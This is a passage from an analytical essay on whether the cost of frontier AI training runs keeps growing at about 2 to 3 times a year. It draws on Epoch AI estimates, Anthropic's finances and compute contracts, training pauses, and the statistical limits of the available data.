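The compute used in a single training run can keep growing faster than the world total for some time, because one run uses so little of that total. If Grok 4 ran on 100,000 H100s, it used less than 1 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent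 after five.

Once frontier developers can no longer take share from other companies, they can't grow faster than the industry. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This is a strong reason to expect slower growth around the end of the decade, but it doesn't explain why the known record stopped rising in mid-2025.

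The limit on the length of training runs could slow compute growth sooner, after 2027 according to Epoch AI, unless developers compensate by spreading each run over more chips or sites.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that money is not an immediate obstacle for the leading companies. The prospectus supports this, showing that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A $4.4 billion training run would use about 3 percent of that.

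Anthropic's contracts also point to further growth. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has already ordered much of what it will use in 2027. Its agreement with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December 2026. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the third quarter. But Anthropic can leave the agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, and buying too much capacity is risky. In an early 2026 podcast quoted by Hindustan Times, Dario Amodei said a company that buys for tenfold yearly growth but gets fivefold growth would "go bankrupt".

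Developers also paused some training in 2026, which may have delayed large runs. A delay has a fairly small effect on the trend. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the expected record cost rises by about 8 percent a month, so a model released two months late costs about 14 percent less than the trend predicts for its release date. Pauses would have to delay the record run by more than nine months to lower growth since GPT-4 from 2.4 to 2.0 times a year. A pause may not affect the cost estimates at all, because they include only the hours when chips are training and not the value that chips lose while idle.

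A lasting agreement to slow down would matter more. It could reduce the cost of future runs, but it can't account for the missing records of late 2025 and early 2026. Amodei has called for the AI industry to release new capabilities more slowly, according to Reuters, but Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model soon afterwards. The AI newsletter thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless other companies do too.

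### How strongly the evidence favours steady growth

Even complete data might not yet show whether cost growth is speeding up or slowing down. Costs in the original sample typically differed from the trend by a factor of five. Suppose outsiders could estimate the costs of a dozen top-ten models, spread evenly from GPT-4's release to December 2026, and those costs had the same scatter. If the measured growth rate were 2.4 times a year, its 90 percent interval would run from about 1.2 to 5 times a year. Reliably distinguishing 2.4 from 3.5 times a year would take around 70 models.

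The evidence modestly favours steady growth of roughly 2 to 3 times a year. It is strongest for the period up to July 2025, when Grok 4's cost was close to the earlier trend. After that, the evidence is indirect. The largest data centres and AI companies' research budgets both suggest that a training run costing about $1 billion would have been a normal increase for OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

Acceleration to 3.5 times a year is less likely, because it would require a run nine times as expensive as Grok 4. A real slowdown, to 2.0 times a year or below, is more plausible. It would mean that OpenAI and Anthropic multiplied their research budgets without spending more than $490 million on any final run, which is a real possibility after GPT-5. A disclosed chip-hour count from a single 2026 flagship model could confirm the slowdown or rule it out.
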